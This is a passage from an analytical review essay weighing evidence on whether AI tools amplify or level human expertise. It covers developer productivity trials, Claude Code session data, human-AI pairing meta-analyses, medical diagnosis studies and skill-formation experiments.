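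METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of the refusals and withheld tasks described earlier. Withheld tasks can make the measured time saving much too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.6, a saving of 22%. If the developer withholds the two tasks with the 90% saving from the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 5%.

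The trial's design caused other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do half of their tasks without AI. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to abandon longer tasks, the finished tasks in the no-AI group will be shorter on average, and AI will appear to save less time than it does.

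Agents also made time harder to measure. In the first trial, developers mostly worked on one task at a time. By late 2025, some did another task while an agent worked, and they found it hard to say how long each had taken. Others told METR that their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in code quality or the amount of documentation, so the two sets of times don't measure quite the same work.

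METR still concluded that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says more firmly that recent models seem to speed developers up materially.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether AI helped some tasks and people more than others. AI reduced task time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten a lot, so they seem to have had some idea of where it would help. The developer who gained most saved 25%, but that figure is probably too high, because the best of 57 results is usually partly due to luck.

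### What developers say about themselves

METR (2026) then turned to a survey, which doesn't require people to give up AI. From February to April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how much more they achieved with AI. The survey distinguished speed from value. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour rather than two days does that task much faster, but the chart may add little to the project.

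The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. People who used AI more, had used it for longer, or worked with Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains in value.

That pattern could arise because skill with AI grows with practice, or because people who gain a lot keep using AI while those who gain little give up. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

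Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown, AI was already raising the value of their work by 30%. The trial gives a reason to discount such estimates, though it doesn't contradict them, because it studied different people and measured time rather than value. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff, who know about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

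Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

### More code, but not much more software

Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 developers to measure how activity on GitHub changed when people adopted agents. The table shows how much each kind of work increased 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with similar developers a year earlier.

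| What developers produced | Gain with autocomplete | Gain with interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents increased every kind of output more than autocomplete did, but the gains were smaller for work closer to a usable product. Developers with interactive agents wrote more than eight times as much code but published only 20% more releases. The number of new apps in the main app stores also rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not.

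The researchers attribute this to bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the code, fit the parts together and decide when the product is ready. They estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In Benzell and Myers's formula this corresponds to ρ = −3, well below the Cobb–Douglas value of 0. If coding and reviewing count equally and AI multiplies the code by ten while reviewing stays the same, output rises by only 26%, and multiplying the code by a thousand would add almost nothing more.

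If reviewing code is the bottleneck, a developer who reviews faster or better should get much more out of an agent. This is a good argument for the force multiplier view, because experienced people are good at judging code. But Demirer and colleagues sorted developers only by how active they had been, and did not measure how well anyone reviewed code.

When developers are sorted that way, the pattern resembles the one for autocomplete. Interactive agents raised weekly commits by 217% among the least active quarter, from about 0.4 to 1.3, and by 62% among the most active quarter, from about 20.7 to 33.5. The least active gained far more in percentage terms, but the gap in weekly commits between the two groups grew by more than half.

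Unlike METR's trials, this study did not assign the tools at random, and people often adopt a tool when they are about to do a lot of work. To check for this, the researchers looked at two tools without AI. People who subscribed to GitHub Pro showed a burst of activity that soon faded. People who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, ended up with 23% more commits, though Docker itself may have caused part of that increase. The 109% increase for agents is much larger, so timing can't explain most of it.

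Better models seem to have mattered more than practice. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early adopters of Copilot's autocomplete, whose model did not change during the period studied, showed no such rise. This is somewhat at odds with Willison's claim of a steep learning curve, though commits might not reflect the skills he has in mind.

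Experienced developers use agents differently. A study of tens of thousands of Cursor users by the economist Suproteem Sarkar found that experienced developers write more plans before coding, according to Schulz in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a post by Cursor's maker. LeadDev, a trade publication, adds that they more often ask the agent to explain code or draw up a plan instead of writing code straight away. These findings don't show whether such habits get better results.

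### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks directly at the results of about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people worked with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than people, read and classify the conversations.

The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and noted whether the person or Claude had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which concern what to do and when the work is finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

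The model also rated each person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating is meant to capture expertise in the domain of the task at hand. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must follow to reconcile the accounts, and notices when the script handles an unusual case wrongly.

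Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, in the same month, on the same subject and of similar estimated value. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while groups rated intermediate or above did so in 28% to 33%. A verified success had to achieve what the person wanted and leave hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit that matched the request. If partial successes count, the rates are 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the other groups.

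Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. People with a working grasp of the problem did almost as well as those with deep mastery. This fits poorly with the view that AI mainly multiplies skill, since experts should then have done much better than intermediates.

Experts got more work out of each instruction. Claude typically took about five actions and wrote 600 words per message from a novice, compared with about twelve actions and 3,200 words per message from an expert. Clear requests may let Claude go further before it needs help. Experts may also bring bigger jobs, though some of the difference remains after allowing for the type and value of the work.

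When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Verified success after trouble rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. These figures probably understate experts' ability to recover, because their troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as novices' and so were probably harder.

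A background in coding mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. When partial successes were included, the gap was one percentage point. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Managers may be good at delegating, but they may also be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

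So a lawyer who understands the contracts may do nearly as well with Claude Code as a programmer does. This supports Goedecke's claim that knowing the subject matters most, and suggests that programmers whose main skill is writing code may have little advantage.

### How far to trust the Claude Code study

The study shows who succeeds with Claude Code, but it doesn't measure how much Claude Code helps them, because it has no record of what the same people would have done without it. Suppose novices could have finished 1% of these tasks by themselves and experts 25%. Claude would then have added 14 points to the novices' success rate and at most 8 to the experts', narrowing the gap between them. If the experts could have finished only 5%, Claude would have amplified their skill. Anthropic says that domain expertise "amplifies effective use of the tool", but its data fit both cases.

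The ratings also depend on each other. A model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes well can make the user look more expert. If Claude misunderstands a request and has to correct the user repeatedly, the user may seem like a novice and the session may also fail. An expert who types a lazy request would also get a low expertise rating. Evidence such as passing tests makes the success rating more objective, but not the expertise rating. Independently testing each person's knowledge beforehand would solve the problem.

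Nobody assigned people or tasks at random. Anthropic's comparisons adjust for the type, value and subject of the work, but experts may still choose problems that they know Claude can solve. If they do, their success would come partly from skill in choosing problems, which the consultants described in the previous section lacked, and not only from knowing the subject.

The study also leaves out the work in which people are least involved. Anthropic excluded sessions run from other companies' code editors, and sessions in which a program or a single command starts Claude Code and nobody responds to it. It says that the second kind, non-interactive use, makes up a substantial share of activity. If AI is replacing human judgement anywhere, it is probably there. A study limited to conversations will find that people contribute to the planning, because it excludes the sessions in which they contribute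 nothing.

Anthropic also sells the product it studied, Claude Code, and would benefit if people believed that it works for every profession without making expertise worthless. The company did publish the limits of its method and some unflattering numbers, such as the low rate of verified success even for experts. But outsiders can't check the private transcripts, and nobody knows whether people used the code from the sessions counted as successes.

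Anthropic also describes two changes that would alter its view. It would take a shrinking advantage for experts as a sign that models had begun to provide the judgement that people now contribute. In the invented job described earlier, the gap between novice and expert disappears once AI plans better than the expert. It would take a growing share of successful coding sessions by people outside software as a sign that programming was becoming an ordinary part of other jobs. Up to April 2026, the gap in success between software workers and everyone else stayed at about five points, though both groups were succeeding more often.

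The first sign may be hard to interpret, because people change what they ask for as models improve. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. If people keep giving Claude harder work, expertise could continue to matter just as much overall even as it stops mattering for the tasks of a year ago. Anthropic would have to track the same kinds of task across successive models to detect that.

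## Does the person still add anything to what the AI does alone?

Anthropic's study left out Claude Code sessions in which nobody responded to Claude, so it can't show how well Claude would have done without people. This matters for the force multiplier view because an AI might raise a skilled person's output and still do better without that person, in which case the best result wouldn't depend on the person's skill. Three-arm tests, which score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, can show where this happens.

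### Pooling the three-arm tests

The largest pool of evidence is *AutoAnalysis*, a self-updating meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. Its latest run, dated 26 October 2026, includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences).

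For the 171 comparisons from 54 experiments that included the AI alone, the team also measured the pair against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the pair did worse (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

This comparison is slightly biased against the pair, because luck inflates the higher of two scores. Suppose a person and an AI are equally good and the researchers score each 50 times. One will score higher by chance, and its average will be about 0.08 SD above the true level. A pair that was just as good would seem slightly worse. But that bias is too small to explain a gap of 0.35.

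Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) had found much the same in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, a person working with AI did better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When the person was stronger alone, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

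One of the experiments they included illustrates the pattern well, because it gave similar people an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. Comeau and Willison say something similar about experienced developers.

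The results in the same table also look like levelling. People gained 14 points from the AI on the hotel reviews, where they were weak, and only 9 on the birds, where they were strong. Both patterns can hold at once, so an expert who notices that they do better with the AI than it does alone may call it a multiplier, even though a novice gained more from it. But the table compares tasks rather than people, so it doesn't show that a bird expert would gain less than a beginner.

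The 2026 analysis similarly found that AI helped people most when it was stronger than they were, which was mainly in decision tasks, where people choose among set options. On creative tasks, people and AI did about equally well alone. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a job, compared with both the person alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the two (p = 0.031). This makes sense if the usual problem is that both do the whole task and the person then picks the wrong answer. Benzell and Myers also expect people to divide work this way, delegating to AI the parts it does better. In 2024 the team had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not clearly different from zero.

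### How far to trust the pooled figures

The team attributes about 93% of the variation in results to real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.35 is a poor guide to any particular job. Eight of the 54 experiments were outliers, and without them the average shrinks to −0.20. Researchers can also include an AI-alone arm only when the AI can attempt the whole task, which leaves out work such as running a software project for months, where people may contribute the most.

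The findings about who is stronger and how the work is divided are exploratory. The team tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in others. For example, an experiment that splits the work between people and AI may also have better-designed software or more willing participants.

AI agents did nearly all of the reviewing, using OpenAI's models to search, select papers and copy out the numbers. The team checked 30 papers at each stage. A separate auditing agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. These checks are reassuring but small, and models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

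The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually test models that are a year or more old by publication. Newer models should be stronger alone on more tasks. If the 2024 pattern holds, people will then reduce the quality of the result on more tasks, unless they find better ways to work with AI.

Most experiments give people little time to adapt to the AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt to repeated use. With practice, people might learn when to trust an algorithm, or they might start accepting everything it suggests.

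### Doctors

Medicine has many three-arm tests, partly because doctors' answers can often be checked against a confirmed diagnosis. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings from two studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, a skin cancer. In each reading, one clinician judged one case. The AI systems were image readers rather than LLMs.

Clinicians and AI both gave a probability of disease, p, which Khosravi and Huo scored as 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 otherwise. For a patient who has melanoma, a probability of 80% scores 0.96 and a probability of 50% scores 0.75.

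| Setting | Gain over clinician alone | Difference from AI alone | Share of the gap to the AI that clinicians closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, design 2, with patient history | +0.0024 | −0.0143 | 14% |
| X-ray, design 2, without history | +0.0056 | −0.0175 | 24% |
| X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.0106 | −0.0157 | 40% |
| X-ray, design 3, without history | +0.0185 | −0.0246 | 43% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 | −0.0328 | 68% |
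| Melanoma, AI without explanations | +0.0836 | −0.0206 | 80% |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone. Two of the gains over clinicians alone, both on X-rays with patient history, were too small to distinguish from chance. In the X-ray study, clinicians' performance was closer to the AI's when they could see the patient's history, presumably because it contained information that the image didn't. The groups of clinicians furthest behind the AI gained the most from it. This again resembles levelling, but between groups doing different tasks.

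LLMs have produced similar results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 scored 92% alone. It also describes radiologists who ignored good advice from AI, and others who followed bad advice. In an experiment with mammograms, a supposed AI gave radiologists wrong suggestions, and their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists also lost accuracy, but less than the others, so in that sense skill still counted.

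The NOHARM trial tested a much newer model. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated with 2026 models), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built 100 cases from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. A panel of doctors rated 4,249 possible steps, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do.

The team then asked 101 US generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked, including AI. An LLM compared the plans with the panel's ratings. The score combined precision (the share of recommended steps that were appropriate) and recall (the share of appropriate steps that the plan included). Steps where a mistake could do more harm had more weight.

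Physicians scored higher with AI than with conventional resources, but lower than leading AI systems alone. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that the physicians left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that the physicians' plans combined with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions would have scored higher than either alone.

So the physicians knew things that GPT-5.4 had missed in those conversations, and their knowledge could have improved the result. Their results suffered when they chose among its suggestions, as the weaker owners' did in the Kenyan business trial. The hypothetical pair would have outperformed GPT-5.4 by accepting every suggestion. But the calculation compares the pair with GPT-5.4 as the physicians used it, in conversations that averaged 1.8 exchanges, not with the best AI working from the full case.

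The scoring may exaggerate the physicians' weakness, because some of the gap between them and the AI reflects how much they wrote rather than how well they understood the patient. A plan with a precision of 0.9 but a recall of 0.5 scores only about 0.64, so short plans lose points even when nearly everything in them is right. The LLM that graded the plans often marked a step as missing if the writer had only implied it. Physicians who thought counselling or follow-up was somebody else's job would also have lost points for leaving it out.

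A high score also doesn't mean the AI was safe to use alone. Across 20 recent LLMs and four specialised medical tools, following the AI's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

The advice should therefore be checked, though the checker may not need to be a person. Wu and colleagues had AI models review each other's plans. This helped when a strong model did the final review, and teams that mixed models from different companies did better than single-company teams that reviewed their own work, probably because the mixed models' mistakes overlapped less. Experts also add value by making different mistakes from the AI, so stronger AI reviewers would compete with them in this role.

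### Members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people who had much more to gain from AI than doctors did. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of ten medical situations, such as one that pointed to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

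Working alone from the full description, the LLMs named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

In the transcripts, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, well below what they achieved alone. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and users added more symptoms in only seven of those. Users also dropped many of the correct answers they did get. Of the conditions the LLMs suggested, 34% were correct, compared with 39% of those users listed at the end, so users were hardly better than chance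 at picking out correct suggestions.

This is the strongest evidence in this section that the user's skill matters. With the same model, the result depended on whether somebody described the problem fully and recognised the right answer. Much of this effect doesn't show up in studies that gave participants a ready-made brief, such as the Argentine trial.

Bean and colleagues' result is not quite evidence of amplification, because they didn't give the same LLMs to doctors, so nobody knows how much more a doctor would have gained. The LLMs tested "alone" also had expert help, since three doctors had written the descriptions and chosen which symptoms to include. A sick person at home has to work out which symptoms are worth mentioning. The models date from 2024, and one that asked better questions might learn more from the patient, which would make the user's skill matter less.

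### When the pair beats both

People sometimes add something that the AI lacks, as in the stock-ordering experiment described earlier. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) found a possible example in radiology by reversing the usual roles of doctor and AI. Doctors often inject a contrast dye before a second brain scan because it makes some tumours show up more brightly. The task was to predict from the first scan whether a tumour would brighten. Eleven radiologists with 5 to 20 years of experience each judged 100 cases, as did a purpose-built AI model that was not an LLM.

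| Who made the final judgement | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |
| Radiologist, after seeing the model's answer | 0.743 |
| Model alone | 0.824 |
| Model, after receiving the radiologist's answer and confidence | 0.841 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on tumours that did and did not brighten, so guessing scores 0.5. When radiologists made the final decision, the pair did worse than the model alone, as in the X-ray and melanoma studies. The pair did best when the model made the final decision and used the radiologist's opinion as evidence, scoring about ten points higher than when the same radiologists decided with the same scans and model. The model gained only 1.7 points from the radiologists' help, which may be due to chance because the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.774 to 0.874 alone and 0.791 to 0.891 with help).

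The radiologists' results are weak evidence of amplification. Years of experience explained 38% of the variation in their accuracy with the model's help and 16% without it, though the 16% was not statistically significant. Experienced radiologists may have been better at using the model's answers. But eleven people are too few to establish this, and Ruffle and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether the relationship between experience and accuracy differed with and without the model.

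A coding benchmark shows a clearer advantage for the pair. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) recruited 45 computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot's agent, with an hour per task. People solved 17 of 90 tasks (18.9%) alone and 28 of 90 (31.1%) with the agent. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone through Copilot, solved 0.67%. The pair's advantage over the person was largest on the hardest tasks, where people solved 6.7% alone and 23.3% with the agent.

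Luo and colleagues chose tasks that would produce this result. They kept only tasks that the leading models of July 2025 almost always failed, and made them awkward for AI by adding vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code. They also added enough repetitive work that a person would struggle to finish each task by hand. The benchmark therefore shows that some tasks need both a person and AI, but not how common such tasks are at work. As Luo and colleagues note, whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and some of these tasks may no longer need one.

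The AI also contributed to the planning, not only the execution. About half of the participants adopted a basically different approach that it had proposed, such as another algorithm. Twelve of the 15 best performers reported using it for ideas of this kind. Their skill may have lain partly in recognising when the AI's plan was better than their own.

### Mathematics and cryptography

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems were also doing research that few people could have done. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven with almost no guidance. Terence Tao, by contrast, worked with ChatGPT through a patient conversation.

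Mathematicians had already done some of the work by choosing questions that matter and stating them exactly. Goedecke's point that the hard part is saying what one wants may still hold here, but the skill belonged to the people who posed the problems, not to whoever typed the prompt. Mathematical proofs are also unusually easy to check. If the model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a program can verify every step, which removes most of the burden of judgement that Dang and Nguyen describe. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the manuscripts came with such code. Without it, readers have to find the errors themselves. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error.

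Using a single prompt tests only what the AI can do alone. These results show that expert guidance was often unnecessary, but they don't show whether it would have helped with the remaining problems, because nobody has reported how many more of the 4,000 the same model would have solved with a specialist guiding it.

Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in an older version of RSA encryption within weeks, according to *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, 2026). RSA is widely used, and the older version has 1024-bit keys. One weakness gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking many keys at once. The experts may have been essential, since looking for a weakness is a much vaguer task than proving a stated theorem. But the work did not include a run in which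 the agents worked alone, so we can't tell how much the guidance added.

### Choosing what to research

If AI can answer well-posed questions, human skill may matter more in deciding which questions to ask. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether AI has that judgement. Six LLMs were given the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, which the study compared with what people in those fields published in 2026. The LLMs picked up the same topics and methods as people did, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

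An idea can match other researchers' ideas and still be bad, so experts also compared proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the LLMs had apparently not found good directions that everyone else had missed. The comparison favours people, though, because published ideas have survived months of work, while many of their authors' other ideas probably failed before anyone else saw them.

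*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. These scores were used to make a test of 92 pairs of proposals, where the task is to pick the one the researchers preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

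Better models have not closed the gap so far. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so even Fable 5's 60% is hard to tell from guessing, and small differences between models mean little.

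This is the clearest case here of a skill that experts have and current models mostly lack, but the size of the gap depends on how Baig and colleagues built the test. Before the researchers discussed their judgements, their estimated agreement was 53%, hardly better than chance. It rose to 68% after the discussion, counting only judgements they felt strongly about, and to 77% once the team kept only pairs with clearly different scores. The models judged each pair without any discussion. Part of the researchers' advantage was therefore the chance to hear objections and change their minds, which a test could also give to models.

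## Does working with AI build the user's skill or wear it away?

The safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' test had built their judgement over years of doing research, and AI now does much of the work on which people used to practise. This matters for the force multiplier view because AI adds less to a person's output if using it reduces their skill. Suppose that output is proportional to skill, and that AI triples a person's output but they lose a tenth of their remaining skill each year they use it. After eleven years, they would produce less with AI than they first did without it. If using AI builds skill, their advantage would grow instead.

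The quality of work done with AI doesn't show whether the user's skill is growing or wearing away. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what a person produces with the tool from what they can do without it, and defines learning as the change in unaided ability between a test before a period of AI use and another afterwards. Performance with the tool can rise while unaided ability stays the same or falls. Fan's clearest example is a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Those with the chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on the later exam, which they took without it.

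Psychologists have long known that people often retain more from practice that feels harder because they must recall things and find their own mistakes. An assistant that removes this difficulty may therefore reduce how much they learn.

### Three months with patent lawyers

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, tested professionals without AI after three months in which some of them had used it. Patent lawyers write claims, the sentences that define what an invention's owner can stop others from copying. One careless word can narrow that protection, and learning to write good claims takes years of supervised practice.

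*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026) describes the trial's design in detail, in Korean. The researchers approached 24 law firms that handle patents for Google, and 11 joined. Of the 133 lawyers who took part, 90 chosen at random got an AI writing tool for three months and the other 43 went without. The tool, InFlow, was an unreleased Google product that could rewrite passages, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The trial ran from May 2025 to February 2026, and Google switched InFlow's chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro during that time.

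Each lawyer drafted part of a patent for a made-up invention after about 10 days and another, harder one after about 90. The AI group could use InFlow for both. Then, without any AI, everyone corrected a draft full of errors. Patent lawyers correct one another's drafts at work, looking for "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that can needlessly narrow a claim. Two lawyers from an outside firm marked each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. "Senior" lawyers had at least seven years of experience.

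| Task | Could the AI group use AI? | Lawyers who finished (without AI / AI group) | Advantage of the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | Yes | 35 / 70 | 0.34 SD |
| Drafting, day 90 | Yes | 31 / 67 | 0.38 SD |
| Correcting a draft, day 90 | No | 29 / 62 | Seniors 0.45 SD, juniors none on average |

The drafting gain at 10 days would move an average lawyer up by about 10 percentile points. Juniors gained more than seniors on the drafting tasks, so AI narrowed the gap between them on work done with it. On the unaided test, seniors who had used AI for three months beat seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that more of them scored well and more scored badly. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, writes that Autor and colleagues interpret this wider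 spread as a sign that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

In written answers to Fortune, Autor called AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*). The tool brought juniors' work closer to seniors' work, but without it the seniors had pulled further ahead. He thinks this happened because only people who already had a mental model of the job could use AI to improve their skill. If he is right, AI narrows differences in output now but widens differences in the expertise people will bring to it later.

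The evidence for the second half of the phrase is weak. Only 24 juniors took the unaided test, 17 who had worked with AI and seven who had not. By a rough calculation, groups that small give a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.9 SD, so the trial could have missed a gain or loss among juniors as large as the seniors' gain. The margin for the seniors is about 0.5 SD, so the size of their gain is also uncertain. "Disequalizer" refers to the difference between the two gains, which has a margin of about 1 SD, more than twice the difference the researchers found. The evidence for a split among juniors is no stronger, because with groups this small, one group's scores would have to be about twice as spread out as the other's before chance became an unlikely explanation.

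The researchers had planned for better data, with up to 350 lawyers and the correcting task in both rounds, according to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025). They used the task only in the second round, so they have no early score to measure each lawyer's progress. Correcting other people's drafts is also closer to a senior's job than a junior's, and an unaided drafting test might have shown something different. The result also doesn't show that the juniors got worse, because they were compared with other juniors who spent the same three months learning in the ordinary way.

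According to Lichtenberg, Google conducted the trial and paid its direct costs, and all six of Autor's co-authors were Google employees. Autor, an economist at MIT, is also a visiting fellow at Google, whose representatives described the paper as independent research he did as part of that fellowship. The outside graders make bias in the scores less likely, and a company hoping to sell a writing tool is unlikely to have wanted the result on juniors. The drafting gains suit Google, but they agree with the results of many trials in which it had no role.

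### Learning something new with AI

The lawyers were getting better at their own profession, but Wiles and colleagues tested Boston Consulting Group consultants on data science. Most of these consultants had never written code. Each did two 90-minute tasks, and those given GPT-4 beat the others by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. With GPT-4, consultants who already had some coding skill matched the firm's data scientists on coding and statistics, but a large gap remained on prediction.

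Afterwards everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better than the rest. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it. Three hours is a short time to learn data science, so the result is weak evidence about what months of such work would do. The consultants with ChatGPT also became worse than the others at guessing which problems it could solve, which is part of AI-use skill, even though they had spent longer with the tool.

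In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Fan reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The engineers with AI were not significantly faster.

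Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of how people had worked and found six patterns. In the three that preserved learning, engineers kept thinking about the code, for instance by asking the assistant to explain it. Engineers who had the assistant write or debug the code for them scored far lower, though those who delegated everything saved some time. But the engineers chose how to work, and the ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better prepared to begin with.

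### Years of practice among competitive programmers

A trial that lasts an hour or even three months can't show what years of practice with AI do. Yao studied this using the 2018 to 2025 records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website where programmers solve puzzles and compete for a rating. Some of them reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants work under supervision and without AI.

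Yao assumes that unaided skill, z, depends on effort, e, and AI use, a:

z = L(e, a), with L(0, a) = 0

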